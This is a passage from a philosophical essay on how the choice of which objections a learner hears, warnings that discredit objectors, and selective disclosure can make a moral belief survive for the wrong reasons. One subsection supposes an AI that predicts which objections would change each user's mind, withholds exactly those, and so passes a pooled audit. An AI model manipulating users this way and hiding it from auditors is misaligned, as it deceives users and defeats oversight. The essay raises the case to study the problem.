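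Openness to unanswered cases is the hardest of the three to achieve, because Papageorgis and McGuire found that refuting some objections also made people more resistant to objections that nobody had refuted. A teacher might state two objections fairly and answer both well, yet leave the class thinking that every other objection must be just as weak. McGuire's refutations encouraged this by first calling the belief obviously true and mentioning that one occasionally heard "misguided attacks" on it. A better teacher would tell the class which objections she can't answer. She might admit that she doesn't know what to say to a family that herds goats where no crops will grow, and that she would have to change her mind if their case showed her rule to be unjust.

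No teacher can cover every difficulty, and a lesson for seven-year-olds will leave out most of them. These omissions need not count against her if she doesn't pretend the lesson is complete. Outsiders will disagree about whether some refutations work, for the same reason they disagree about which moral objections are sound. They can more easily agree on whether opponents recognise their own objection in her version of it, whether her facts are correct, and whether she ever mentions a case she can't answer.

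A tester who didn't see how a learner was prepared can look for the effects in the learner. This example uses invented figures to compare what immunising and teaching might do for a learner who starts with little ability to tell sound objections from unsound ones.

| Learner | Yields to sound objections | Yields to unsound objections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | 65% | 55% | 0.26 |
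| After immunising | 30% | 22% | 0.25 |
| After teaching | 70% | 15% | 1.56 |

Immunising has barely changed the learner's judgment and only raised her threshold for changing her mind. As with learners A and B, a tester needs sound objections to notice this. She keeps her view against them 70 per cent of the time after immunising, and 30 per cent after teaching. The objections should be ones her teacher never covered, because a learner who has memorised a few honest concessions will look more open-minded than she is.

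Even excellent teaching can mislead a tester about why a learner changed their mind, just as Martin's later reading could. If Martin takes a class after the retreat with a teacher who meets all three criteria, the answers he learns there can't be what changed his mind. Ruth heard many of her answers while she was still eating meat and arguing with her brother, so they could have helped change hers. To judge whether an update was earned, a tester has to find out when the learner received the answers as well as how good they were.

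## Discrediting objectors before they speak

The leader of Martin's retreat could turn him against the people who will raise objections, without refuting any of the objections, even the weak ones. "Your friends will say we brainwashed you," the leader might say. "Meat-eaters always say that, because they can't face what they do." Martin can then go home, hear his friends out, and find that nothing they say changes his mind.

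### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes groups that don't hear outsiders from groups that don't believe them. In an *epistemic bubble*, some relevant voices are missing, often by accident. Nguyen imagines someone who gets the news from Facebook friends who are all reliable professors of aesthetics. This person would be well informed about art in New York but might not notice their country sliding into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders, but they trust one another far more. To belong, they must also accept certain beliefs, including some that justify distrusting everyone else.

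Simply hearing a new voice may change the mind of someone in a bubble, who has no particular reason to dismiss it, but someone in an echo chamber already has a reason. In 2016, members of an online forum believed that leading Democrats were running a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. One of them, Edgar Welch, went in with an assault rifle to investigate, found no children and gave himself up to the police. Forum members took his report as evidence that he was a paid actor, and so as further confirmation of the conspiracy.

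Some researchers doubt that echo chambers exist, because most people see news from across the political spectrum. Nguyen replies that this shows only that few people live in bubbles. A tester could make the same mistake by counting the objections a learner has heard, since the count doesn't measure how much weight she gave them.

The evidence that exposure to opposing views strengthens echo chambers is thinner than the evidence that it fails to break them. Nguyen relies mainly on a study by Jamieson and Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who taught his listeners to distrust the mainstream media. Their beliefs survived frequent exposure to opposing views, but this doesn't show that the exposure strengthened them. To support that claim, Nguyen offers cases like the pizza restaurant and an argument taken from the philosopher Endre Begby.

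### "My opponents will tell you"

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby 2021) describes speakers who assert something and warn listeners to expect evidence against it. These speakers suggest that the evidence is misleading or that they have already taken it into account, and they do not mean the warning to make listeners less confident. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) quotes Begby's general formula: "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p".

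In one of Begby's examples, the American television presenter Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing people and the cost of doing business. O'Reilly gave no argument against the recession explanation and only let viewers know that he had heard of it. The retreat leader goes a little further, because he also tells Martin that his friends will have a discreditable motive for what they say.

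Such warnings obviously work on some people. Begby makes the more surprising claim that they can change what it is rational for a listener to believe. One of his arguments starts from trust. A patient is justified in taking her doctor's word that a lump is harmless only if she is also justified in thinking that he has weighed the evidence properly. Suppose he adds that she will read on some websites that it is cancer. That remark is part of his assessment of the evidence, so she cannot consistently trust the assessment and ignore the remark.

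The doctor's warning is a kindness, and Begby accepts that evidential preemption can guide people through evidence too complicated for them to sort out alone. He calls the exploitative form "epistemic grooming".

He also argues from probability that evidence we already expected tends to change our beliefs less than evidence that surprises us, and that a warning makes the objection expected.

### What a warning does to the numbers

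A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose Martin comes home from a retreat with a credence of 0.8, or odds of 4:1, that eating meat is wrong. Paula, an old friend whose judgment he has always respected, tells him he is mistaken. Before the retreat, Martin would have put the chance of her saying this at 20 per cent if his view is true and 80 per cent if it is false. By those estimates, her objection is four times as likely if his view is false, so it divides his odds by four, to 1:1, and his credence drops to 0.5.

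Now suppose the leader has warned Martin that Paula will object whether or not the view is true, and Martin completely believes this. He now puts the chance of her objecting at 100 per cent in either case, so her objection is no evidence about the view, and his credence stays at 0.8.

The comparison between the two chances matters more here than surprise. If Paula burst into song, Martin would be astonished but would learn nothing about meat. He also doesn't have to believe the warning completely. The table shows what happens if he thinks it may be right and, if it is wrong, expects Paula to react as he would have expected before he heard it.

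| Chance that the warning is right | Paula objects if his view is right | Paula objects if his view is wrong | His credence after she objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 92% | 98% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

A warning that Martin thinks no more reliable than a coin toss still removes most of the force of Paula's objection.

The table assumes that the warning is equally likely to be right whether or not eating meat is wrong. But Martin may reason that a man who is right about meat is probably right about meat-eaters too. Suppose Martin gives the warning a 90 per cent chance of being right if eating meat is wrong and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. Then Paula would object 92 per cent of the time if eating meat is wrong and 88 per cent of the time if it is not. Her objection therefore raises Martin's credence that eating meat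 is wrong from 0.80 to 0.81.

Nguyen calls this a *disagreement-reinforcement mechanism*. In his deliberately silly example, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of all outsiders and will make them deny that the ghosts exist. Each denial then fulfils his prediction, which seems to give his followers a reason to trust him more. But outsiders would also deny the ghosts if there were none, so the followers should give him no credit for predicting it. Martin's small increase likewise depends on his thinking that Paula might have kept quiet if he were wrong.

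### Two experts and a coin toss

Butzer objects that this kind of calculation leaves out how the warning itself should affect the listener's confidence. When the leader mentions Paula, Martin learns that a sensible friend will disagree with him, and that is already evidence against his view. If he believes the leader's prediction, his confidence should drop from 0.8 to 0.5 while he is still at the retreat, then stay at 0.5 when Paula speaks. Begby would be right that her objection changes nothing when it comes, but only because Martin should already have allowed for it.

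In Butzer's opening example, you have lost your phone and ask a stranger the time. The stranger says that others may tell you it is four o'clock, but that it is two. You would trust her less than if she had just said two. Begby anticipated such examples and answered that they lack a "plausible back story" about why anyone would be wrong about the time or want to mislead you. He expects evidential preemption to work best on moral and political subjects, where people already think of the other side as opponents.

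Butzer therefore turns to abortion and the United States Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. A passer-by tells you that the court should have respected precedent, but that others will defend the decision. If the next person you ask does defend it, it would be absurd to ignore him because the passer-by predicted it. If a professor of constitutional law had told you the same thing, you would have good reason to discount what you hear in a bar, but you should have trusted her over the people there even if she had never mentioned them. If she says that other professors of constitutional law disagree with her, she weakens her own case. Butzer concludes that the reason to discount objectors comes entirely from the speaker's expertise and not from the warning.

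Thomas Kelly's objection concerns the order of evidence. His earlier paper *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* sets out a principle he calls the *commutativity of evidence*. If what you should believe depends on your total evidence, then the order in which you got it should not matter.

Butzer reports an objection that Kelly makes to Begby. Kelly imagines two equally good experts, Smith and Jones, each ready to warn you about the other. You toss a coin to decide whom to see first. If such warnings had the force Begby claims, you should side with whichever expert you saw first, even though you would hear the same two people say the same things in either order. Kelly thinks this nearly reduces Begby's position to absurdity.

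Begby agrees about the coin toss and says that warnings need the right background to work. Butzer also agrees about the case, but he doubts that Kelly's argument should rest so much on order. Begby has a "hunch" that order may matter for evidence about other evidence, so an argument that assumes it never matters may beg the question. The warning doesn't have to come first, because a speaker can reply, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" after you report the objection.

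The calculation supports Butzer on this point. If Paula speaks first, Martin drops to 0.5. If he then learns, from someone he has good reason to trust completely, that she would have objected in any case, he should return to 0.8. He ends at 0.8 in either order, so reasonable discounting does not require the teacher to speak first. If Martin would have sided with whoever reached him first, something other than the evidence is determining his view.

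### A trusted speaker and an unknown one

In his reply to Kelly, which Butzer quotes, Begby concedes that the warning fails when you know that the experts are equals, and that it is irrelevant when you already know that one is better. He thinks it has its proper effect when you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Smith tells you that p, and that Jones will say otherwise but is unreliable. Jones would otherwise have seemed sincere and credible, and you might have had to become less confident, but the warning means that you need not.

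Butzer answers that you have still learned from Smith that an apparently credible person disagrees, and that you must adjust for this at once. The adjustment may be small if Smith is a known expert.

Butzer's reply does not quite fit this case, because Smith has also told you that Jones is unreliable. Suppose a pharmacist you trust says that a man at the market will call your tablets poison, and that he sells a rival remedy. You now know something about the man that explains what he will say, and it would be strange if that meant you had to worry more about the tablets. If the pharmacist had said only that the man would disagree, Butzer's reply would be much stronger. Butzer closes his own paper with a joking prediction of this kind, that any defence Begby mounts will fail. He gives no reason to distrust Begby, so nobody should think less of Begby's next argument because of the prediction.

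Begby and Butzer disagree less than they seem to when the warning includes a real reason to distrust the objector, because Butzer can treat that reason as ordinary evidence about a witness. They still disagree about whether trusting a speaker's claim requires trusting what the speaker says about opponents. Begby assumes this in the argument from trust, at least unless the listener has some reason for doubt. But a surgeon can be an excellent judge of an operation and a poor judge of the colleagues who advise against it, and anyone who wants to be believed has a motive to discredit opponents.

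Whether order should matter is not settled either. In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Weisberg argues that the standard rules for revising probabilities cannot meet two attractive requirements at once: that order should make no difference, and that what an experience supports should always depend on the listener's background beliefs. A warning works by changing the beliefs against which someone hears an objection, so Begby has some excuse for his hunch.

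### In defence of trusting one's own side

Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, argues that people who discount outsiders are often reasoning as they should. He says that nearly everyone depends on others for most of what they know, and has to decide whom to believe. It makes sense to prefer people who seem competent and seem to wish us well and, on moral questions, people who share our values, since from our point of view they are more likely to get things right. If our group turns out to be unreliable, we will have false beliefs, but so will a careful detective when all the clues wrongly point to the butler. Levy blames the misleading evidence rather than the person who followed it.

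He also doubts that members of an echo chamber can talk one another into ever greater certainty. If Martin gives Paula's testimony no weight because he knew what she would say, he should also give none to the twentieth vegetarian who congratulates him, because he knew that too. Levy concedes that dismissing competent people completely just because they belong to the other side would be irrational, but he thinks this seldom happens. Unless we fully expected the testimony, he says, we become a little less sure of our belief, of the speaker's competence or sincerity, or of both.

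Testers usually measure only what learners believe about the subject, so they can miss a change in what learners think of the objector. If Martin responds to an excellent argument by deciding that Paula is not as bright as he thought, he will appear to have stood firm, and he may then discount the next thing she says.

He could reach that point without any warning from a teacher. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, points out that people have to use their existing beliefs to decide whose judgment to respect. When someone disagrees with them on one moral question after another, they may come to see that person as an "anti-peer", who reliably gets things wrong and whose disagreement is a small reason to feel more confident. Begby argues that this can be a reasonable way to cope with a public debate full of misinformation, though he accepts that it may leave everyone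 collectively worse off.

A moral update can therefore change whom the learner regards as fit to challenge it. Before the retreat, Martin thought Paula had good moral sense. Now he takes her Sunday roasts as evidence that she doesn't. Levy holds that people have to judge their group's reliability from inside it, using evidence the group supplies, so on this view Martin can't easily check his new opinion of Paula from a neutral position. People can sometimes assess a group before they join, but Nguyen's teenager, whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber, never had that chance. The teenager eagerly seeks out new sources and checks their credentials, but uses standards learned at home, and so distrusts outsiders more with every check. Nguyen thinks such a person may be blameless.

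Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield have objected that Levy conflates responding rationally to evidence with belonging to a group that succeeds in finding the truth. Levy addresses this objection in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025). The survival test must also distinguish reasonable trust from an earned update. Even if Levy is right that Martin was reasonable to trust the retreat, it does not follow that Martin earned his update. He may have deferred to people who gave every sign of being trustworthy and still have had no good reason to think that eating meat is wrong.

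Some discrediting is deserved. Nguyen remarks that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been wise to distrust most of the people around him. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that someone who already gets reliable science gains nothing by also listening to a climate change denier. *What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) replies that even a group that passes on only truths harms its members by keeping them from developing reasons that can withstand a challenge. Lackey may well be right that a busy person should skip the denier. But if that person's belief later survives an argument with a denier, her distrust of deniers could explain its survival just as well as her reasons could.

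### When distrust passes the test

If Begby is right, Martin may do nothing wrong and still pass the test for a bad reason. He trusted the leader on what looked like good evidence, believed the warning as he believed the leader's other claims, and gave Paula's objections the little weight they then seemed to deserve. If Kelly and Butzer are right, he either made a mistake by not becoming less confident when he heard the warning, or was relying on trust he already had in the leader. In the second case, the tester would have to find out whether the leader deserved that trust, and she cannot learn that from Martin's calm during the argument.

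A tester can find out whether distrust of the speaker affects someone's answers by varying who makes the objections. Suppose that Martin, a vegetarian, yields to 60 per cent of sound objections and 15 per cent of unsound ones when they come from other vegetarians, but to 5 per cent of each when they come from meat-eaters. His d′, the measure of how well he tells sound objections from unsound ones, is about 1.3 with vegetarians and 0 with meat-eaters. He can tell the two kinds of objection apart, but he doesn't do so when a meat-eater is speaking. A tester who used only meat-eaters would think him hopelessly closed-minded or, if she counted only how often his view survived, would think it very well supported.

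She also has to consider how much of the objection Martin must take on trust. Begby's arguments are about testimony, which a listener accepts on the speaker's word. If Paula says that she has read a study of iron deficiency in vegetarian children, Martin must trust her or look it up, so a reason to think she is biased is relevant. If she points out that he gave up beef for the sake of cows and still buys leather boots, her motives don't matter, because he can see the boots himself. "She would say that" doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency, whoever is right about evidential preemption.

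A teacher can try to cover these cases too by saying, "Clever people will give you arguments you can't answer, but wiser people have answered them." Sometimes a listener should accept this. Most of us couldn't immediately find the flaw in a trick proof that one equals two, but we are right to keep trusting arithmetic because we have tested it ourselves thousands of times. But if Martin keeps his view only because the leader assures him that an answer exists, he is deferring to the leader, even if he stays calm with Paula.

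Sending him better arguments through people he distrusts wouldn't help much either. Nguyen tells the story of Derek Black, a neo-Nazi's child who became a young star of white nationalist radio. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust. Black eventually abandoned the movement and spent years rebuilding a worldview, reading and listening widely to sources that white nationalists had taught their followers to despise.

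Nguyen calls this a *social epistemic reboot*, in which a person suspends their old beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and considers every source afresh. He admits this may be too much to expect of most people, and members of an echo chamber seldom see any reason to begin. He thinks Black's turning point was coming to trust an outsider. If a tester had sent a stranger to debate Black in the first week of college, Black would probably have remained a white nationalist. A year of dinners would have been a better test, although someone who changes their mind for a friend may be responding more to the friendship than to the friend's arguments.

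## Control over which objections a learner meets

If Martin never heard Paula's best objection, the leader of his retreat would not need to discredit her. Mill began his chapter on free discussion by denying that a government may decide which arguments people hear, though he thought there was no longer much danger of this in constitutional countries. A teacher can also decide which arguments students hear by choosing the reading list.

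The objections a learner meets are a sample of those that exist. If the teacher chooses the sample, the survival test is unreliable, even if the learner considers each objection with an open mind. An election poll would be unreliable for the same reason if one of the candidates chose whom to interview, even if everyone answered honestly.

### Ten objections, two of them fatal

Suppose Martin believes that nobody should ever raise animals for food, and that this view is unsound. There are ten objections to it, of which eight have good answers and two are fatal, meaning that either one should make him give up the view. One of the fatal objections might come from a family that herds goats where no crops will grow. Martin has time to hear six objections. To isolate the effect of sampling, suppose he also judges perfectly, so he answers every objection that has an answer and gives up his view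 if he meets one that doesn't.

If a tester draws the six at random, Martin keeps his view only if both fatal objections are among the four he never hears. The chance of that for the first is 4 in 10, and for the second it is then 3 in 9:

4/10 × 3/9 = 2/15

An unsound view would therefore survive about 13 per cent of the time. A sound view would always survive, because all ten objections to it can be answered. Survival is 7.5 times as likely if the view is sound, so an observer who sees the view survive should raise their probability that it is sound from 0.5 to 0.88.

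If the retreat leader picks the six objections, he can leave out both fatal ones. If he does, the unsound view is as certain to survive as a sound one, so the ratio is 1 and the observer's probability should stay at 0.5. Martin might hear the same six objections and give the same answers whether or not the leader picked them, so an observer with only a recording couldn't tell whether the session was good evidence or worthless.

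The table varies the number of objections that Martin hears.

| Objections heard | Unsound view survives a random draw | Ratio for a random draw | Unsound view survives the leader's choice | Ratio for the leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 1.6 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 33% | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | 13% | 7.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 8 | 2% | 45 | 100% | 1 |
| 9 | 0% | No limit | 0% | No limit |

If the leader chooses which of the ten objections Martin hears, Martin can hear eight and still learn nothing, because only two are fatal and the leader can leave both out. A ninth objection would have to be one of those two.

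Often the observer doesn't know who chose the objections. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader picked the six objections, she should expect an unsound view to survive 22 per cent of the time, and the ratio drops from 7.5 to about 4.5. If she thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the ratio is below 1.8.

These ratios compare sound views with unsound ones. Easy objections also make it harder to tell earned updates from unearned ones, because people need few reasons of their own to answer them. If the leader's objections are so easy that 98 per cent of earned views and 95 per cent of unearned ones survive, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.03, compared with 2 in the earlier calculation.

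### Hiding an objection in a complete list

The leader could list all ten objections and still protect the view, for example by stating the fatal ones weakly. "Some people really like goat" is loosely about herders, and Martin can answer it in a moment. He will then believe he has dealt with the herders, and so will a tester who only checks that each topic is covered. This may work better than leaving the objection out, because when Martin finally hears the strong version, he may not realise it is new to him.

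The leader could also make the fatal objections easier to miss while concealing nothing and letting Martin choose what to read. Suppose the leader adds fifty poor objections to the original ten, and Martin, who still has time for only six, picks them at random from the sixty. The chance that Martin misses both fatal ones rises from 13 to 81 per cent, and the ratio falls from 7.5 to about 1.2.

An objection can become harder to accept over time. In his first week as a vegetarian, Martin could have agreed with the herding family and lost nothing. A year later, agreeing would mean admitting that he fell out with his old friends over a mistake. The leader can also choose how long to wait between the easy objections and the hard one. In McGuire's experiments, refuting some objections protected people against new ones a week later but not immediately, so a leader who knew this would delay the hard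 one.

Someone also has to decide when the test is over. Stopping early does no harm if the tester allows for it, for example by using the ratio of 1.6 that comes from surviving two random objections. But it is harmful if the leader stops because he knows which objection is next, or if people later remember only that Martin "heard the other side".

The learner may also stop asking too soon. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, models a person who pays to consult one expert after another without knowing which of them are biased. Biased experts have a reason to imitate unbiased ones, because the person is then less likely to consult anyone else. A leader who wants Martin to stop asking questions might therefore concede a few small points to seem fair-minded.

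A teacher with many learners can select learners instead of objections. If thirty people from the retreat each hear six objections drawn at random, about four of them will keep the unsound view by luck. The leader can then invite those four to speak at the next retreat, and each will truthfully describe a fair test.

### What a suspicious learner can infer

A learner who knows that the leader chose the objections can learn something from what is missing. Economists study this inference with *disclosure games*, in which one person decides which facts to reveal and another decides what to infer from the omissions. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie about them, and whose commission grows with the amount the customer buys. Milgrom proved that if the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something,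 and acts in her own interest whatever he reports, he will end up revealing everything relevant to her decision.

Suppose, for example, that an inspector has given each used car a mark from 1 to 10, with every mark equally common, and each dealer can show the mark or keep quiet. If customers assume that a car whose mark isn't shown is average, about 5.5, every dealer with a 6 or better will show it. The remaining cars now average 3, so the dealers with a 4 or a 5 show their marks too. The dealers with a 3 follow, then those with a 2, until only a dealer with a 1 has no reason to show it.

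If Martin knew there were exactly ten objections, he could treat the leader as those customers treat the dealers. After hearing six, he could ask for the other four and assume the worst about any the leader refused to discuss. A teacher with a sound view would lose nothing by presenting all ten, so a refusal would be strong evidence that the view was unsound.

But Martin doesn't know how many objections exist, which is partly why he needs a teacher. Milgrom's result requires that the customer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, notes that full disclosure can fail when the listener is unsure what evidence the speaker has, when revealing it is costly, or when different speakers want to move the listener's beliefs in different directions.

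A learner who doesn't know how many objections a view faces still has some reason to suspect a teacher who shows only a few, but less than if he knew there were more. Suppose half of all sound views face six objections and the other half face ten, and Martin can't tell how many his own view faces. Of 100 teachers with sound views, 50 show him six objections and 50 show him ten, because they all show everything. Another 100 teachers have unsound views that face ten objections, two of them fatal, and they all show him six harmless ones. If Martin sees six, he should put the probability that the view is sound at 50 out of 150, or 0.33. That is lower than the 0.5 he started with, but if he had known that ten objections existed, he would have lowered it to 0. The 50 teachers who had only six objections to show get less trust than they deserve.

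Rappoport proves that, in a wide range of disclosure games, the speaker does better when the listener thinks the speaker has less evidence. He mentions a "CSI effect", reported by Shelton, Kim and Barak in 2009, in which jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence. On his account, such jurors expect the prosecutor to have more evidence, so they are more suspicious when he doesn't show it. A teacher can likewise gain by making it seem that a debate has few arguments. If Martin believes the leader's remark that "there are really only six arguments for eating meat", he won't ask about the four it leaves out.

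Many people are also less suspicious than these models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told. Someone who buys a bad car gets feedback when it breaks down, but Martin may never get such clear feedback about his view of meat.

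In a second version of Milgrom's game, the customer has time to take in only some of the facts, and the salesman shows her the most favourable ones, even if the product is good. She should conclude that every other fact is no better than the worst one she has seen. Similarly, if the leader has shown Martin the six easiest objections, the other four must be at least as hard as the hardest of those six. Martin should worry if that one gave him trouble. If all six were trivial, he has learned very little about the other four. He still shouldn't accuse the leader of bad faith, because a teacher with a sound view might have chosen the same six to persuade him.

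### Knowing that there is more to hear

Even a learner who can't say which objections are missing may know that some are. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this the problem of *unpossessed evidence*. Milburn (2023), in *Unpossessed Evidence*, gives the example of Pat, a precocious 16-year-old who reads *Science and Human Behavior* by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the first psychology book she has finished. She spends months looking for flaws, but Skinner soon answers each objection she thinks of, or she answers it herself on rereading. She becomes convinced of behaviourism, Skinner's approach to psychology. Then she hears that Noam Chomsky attacked it and persuaded some psychologists and linguists. She doesn't know Chomsky's arguments, but it no longer seems reasonable for her to be so sure.

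Pat spent a long time sincerely testing whether her new belief could survive objections, but she met only the ones she could think of herself, while reading a book that answered many of them.

Ballantyne argues that people who lack most of the evidence on a question have probably missed something that would defeat their belief. He also argues that they can rarely assume they have a *fair sample*, which he defines as one drawn by a process that gives every possible sample of that size the same chance of selection. Only the tester's random six, not the leader's six, is a fair sample in this sense.

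Milburn rejects both arguments. Someone who isn't a doctor hasn't seen most of the evidence about smoking and lung disease, but this gives her no reason to think the rest would change her mind. Milburn thinks Pat's problem is more specific, because she has learned that a person worth taking seriously believes her view is refuted by evidence she hasn't seen. He also doubts that fair samples are worth having. Anyone who wanted to understand free will would rather read the classic works that specialists on opposing sides recommend than a dozen articles and two books drawn at random from everything written about it.

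Fantl (2020), reviewing Ballantyne's book *Knowing Our Limits*, replies that a person can sometimes dismiss an objection she can't answer because the rest of her evidence still favours her belief, as with the trick proof that one equals two. He thinks Ballantyne would have to examine the total evidence for each controversial belief before telling people to hold it less strongly. Fantl's reply seems right for arithmetic, and perhaps for someone who has read widely on both sides of a moral question. It helps Martin much less, because the leader also chose most of the other evidence Martin has about eating meat.

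Martin may have no idea that anything is missing. In 1973 Gilbert Harman used several examples to argue that evidence a person lacks can prevent her from knowing something. Some other philosophers have since used the same examples to argue that missing evidence can also make her belief unjustified. Goldberg objects in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman would have rejected this step. If Harman was right, Martin could be justified in his view even while the leader keeps the fatal objections from him. But an observer who knows what the leader is doing has evidence that Martin lacks, so she shouldn't share his confidence.

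Selecting which objections a learner meets also affects whether an update was earned. If we treat Pat's change of mind like a moral one, it was arguably earned, since she responded to Skinner's arguments and nobody stopped her from finding Chomsky's. If a teacher had hidden Chomsky's attack to make her a behaviourist, the hiding would explain her new belief at least as well as Skinner's arguments would.

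### Misleading people with genuine results

A teacher can mislead people without telling them anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that American tobacco companies adopted in the 1950s. The companies publicised independent research that suited them. They also paid for new research and published only the results they liked.

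In the model, scientists study two treatments. The old one works half the time, and the new one is slightly better, though nobody knows this at first. Scientists who think the new treatment is probably better try it and share their results with colleagues. Policy makers do no research of their own. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and use Bayes' theorem to revise their beliefs as they hear results from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them genuine results from the same scientists, but only those that make the new treatment look worse.

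Under many settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. This happened even though nobody had faked a result and the scientists had published everything.

The propagandist relies on studies that mislead by chance. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, it will fail more often than it succeeds in about 26 per cent of studies with ten patients. The figure drops to about 13 per cent with 100 patients, and below 0.1 per cent with 1,000. Weatherall and colleagues accordingly found that the propagandist was most successful when studies were small, when the treatments were nearly equal, and when policy makers listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist if policy makers still listened to the same number, because there were then more misleading results to choose from.

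A propagandist who can afford to test 1,000 patients does best to treat each patient as a separate study, because he can then publish only the failures, about 450 on average.

The researchers also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist reported two random results or all of them, and often much more slowly. Weatherall and colleagues add that university teachers may also distort the evidence unintentionally, because they can't cover everything in a course and have to use their own beliefs to decide what matters.

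The policy makers in this model accept each result without considering why the propagandist sent it, whereas Milgrom's customer thinks mainly about the salesman's motives. Real learners are probably somewhere in between, and the experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that many are too trusting.

The model fits some parts of moral argument better than others. If Martin's view depends on whether vegetarian children get enough iron, the leader could mislead him by forwarding only the reassuring studies. These studies are like the results in the model, where the outcome depends on the balance of many small pieces of evidence. But a single fatal objection defeats a view, however much evidence supports it. The leader therefore has to keep out every fatal objection, while the propagandist can let policy makers hear a lot of contrary evidence. Two objections are still much easier to keep out than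 a whole scientific literature.

### When an AI chooses the objections

An AI system can choose objections for a learner in several ways at once. It might rank his search results, summarise the pages so that he needn't read them, teach him the subject and later discuss it with him. If he hears the same eight objections each time, he may think that several sources have confirmed there are no others.

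The AI could also tailor its choice of objections to Martin. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each customer or voter. They show that both sides can benefit. People have little time, and some information is more relevant to them than the rest. A teacher does something similar when she chooses the objection that a particular student most needs to hear. But an AI that can predict which objection would change Martin's mind could use that prediction to avoid raising it.

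Such omissions might be hard to detect. Suppose there are ten objections, and each user would change their mind on hearing either of two of them. Which two varies from person to person, but each objection would persuade the same share of users. An AI could show each user only the other eight. An auditor who pooled all the conversations would find that every objection had reached 80 per cent of users, and might conclude that the system was balanced. To find the problem, she would have to compare the objections each person heard with the ones that would have changed that person's mind.

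An AI may also leave out a fatal objection without anyone intending it. Suppose training has left a system with the mistaken belief that modern methods let people grow crops almost anywhere. That mistake makes a worldwide ban on raising animals seem reasonable and the herding family's objection seem ill-informed. If Martin asks for the strongest objections to his view, the system may leave theirs out or mention it last, with a reply about irrigation. Asking it to try harder may not help. Martin's view is then just as certain to survive as when the retreat leader chose the objections.

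Human teachers share their students' mistakes too, and an AI may know of far more objections than any retreat leader. Martin could ask for the best defence of herding that herders have given, and might get it in seconds. But he has to know that herders are worth asking about, and his friends are less likely to tell him if the same system taught them.

### Drawing a better sample

A tester could take the choice away from the teacher by drawing objections at random. But someone has to write the list first, and the draw can't include objections left off it. Someone also has to decide what counts as a single objection, since ten versions of "animals eat each other" would crowd out everything else. Milburn's point about the library also applies to objections. Most are poor, so a random draw from a long list will probably miss the few that matter. If opponents of a view can say which of their objections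 are strongest, the tester should start with those. A random draw is more useful when nobody can tell the strong objections from the weak ones, or when the tester doesn't trust anyone who claims to.

She could also keep some objections secret from the teacher, much as careful scientists hold back part of their data to test a model. The teacher then can't deliberately leave them out of the lessons or rehearse answers to them. But the objections stop being secret once the first few learners talk about them. The best objections are often famous already, and an AI teacher may have learned nearly everything published on the subject. Secrecy also doesn't remove the general resistance to new objections that McGuire found. It raises a moral problem too, because if the tester has a fatal objection to Martin's view and saves it for next year's test, she leaves him in error for a year.

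Hearing from several teachers who disagree may help a learner, since each has a reason to reveal what the others hide, but it does not always bring out every objection. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers may be unnecessary for a listener who is well informed and understands their motives, and is not generally enough for one who is naive or ill-informed. Two teachers may both prefer to avoid the same objection, as when a vegetarian and the owner of a large pig farm debate without either mentioning goats. Weatherall and colleagues suggest consulting as many scientists as possible, and perhaps comparing their results to find the biased sources. A tester could similarly ask several people for lists of objections and look for any that only the teacher has left out, though the result would depend on who those people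 were and whether they were independent of the teacher.

Mill preferred an open call for objections. He wrote that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". With an open call, the tester doesn't need to know in advance which objections exist or who has them. But the herding family may never hear of it, may not speak the language, or may have no time to reply, and some societies have forbidden the people with the most relevant objections to speak. An open call can also attract so many replies that they hide the fatal objections as effectively as the leader's fifty extra ones did. If the tester hires someone to sort the replies, that person chooses which objections the learner meets.

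An open call also can't produce an objection that nobody has thought of yet. Fantl describes another of Ballantyne's arguments, the problem of "counterfactual interlocutors", which starts from the fact that nobody has raised a devastating objection to a belief often only because of historical accident. A philosopher who would have found the objection may have died young or gone into another profession. Mill conceded that when nobody accepts the invitation, or everyone who accepts it fails, "we are far enough from certainty still". He proposed keeping the invitation open, in the hope that people would find a better view if there was one. So even a random draw from every known objection can give the tester too high a ratio, because the objection that would have defeated the view may not be known.

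## Independence of the challengers

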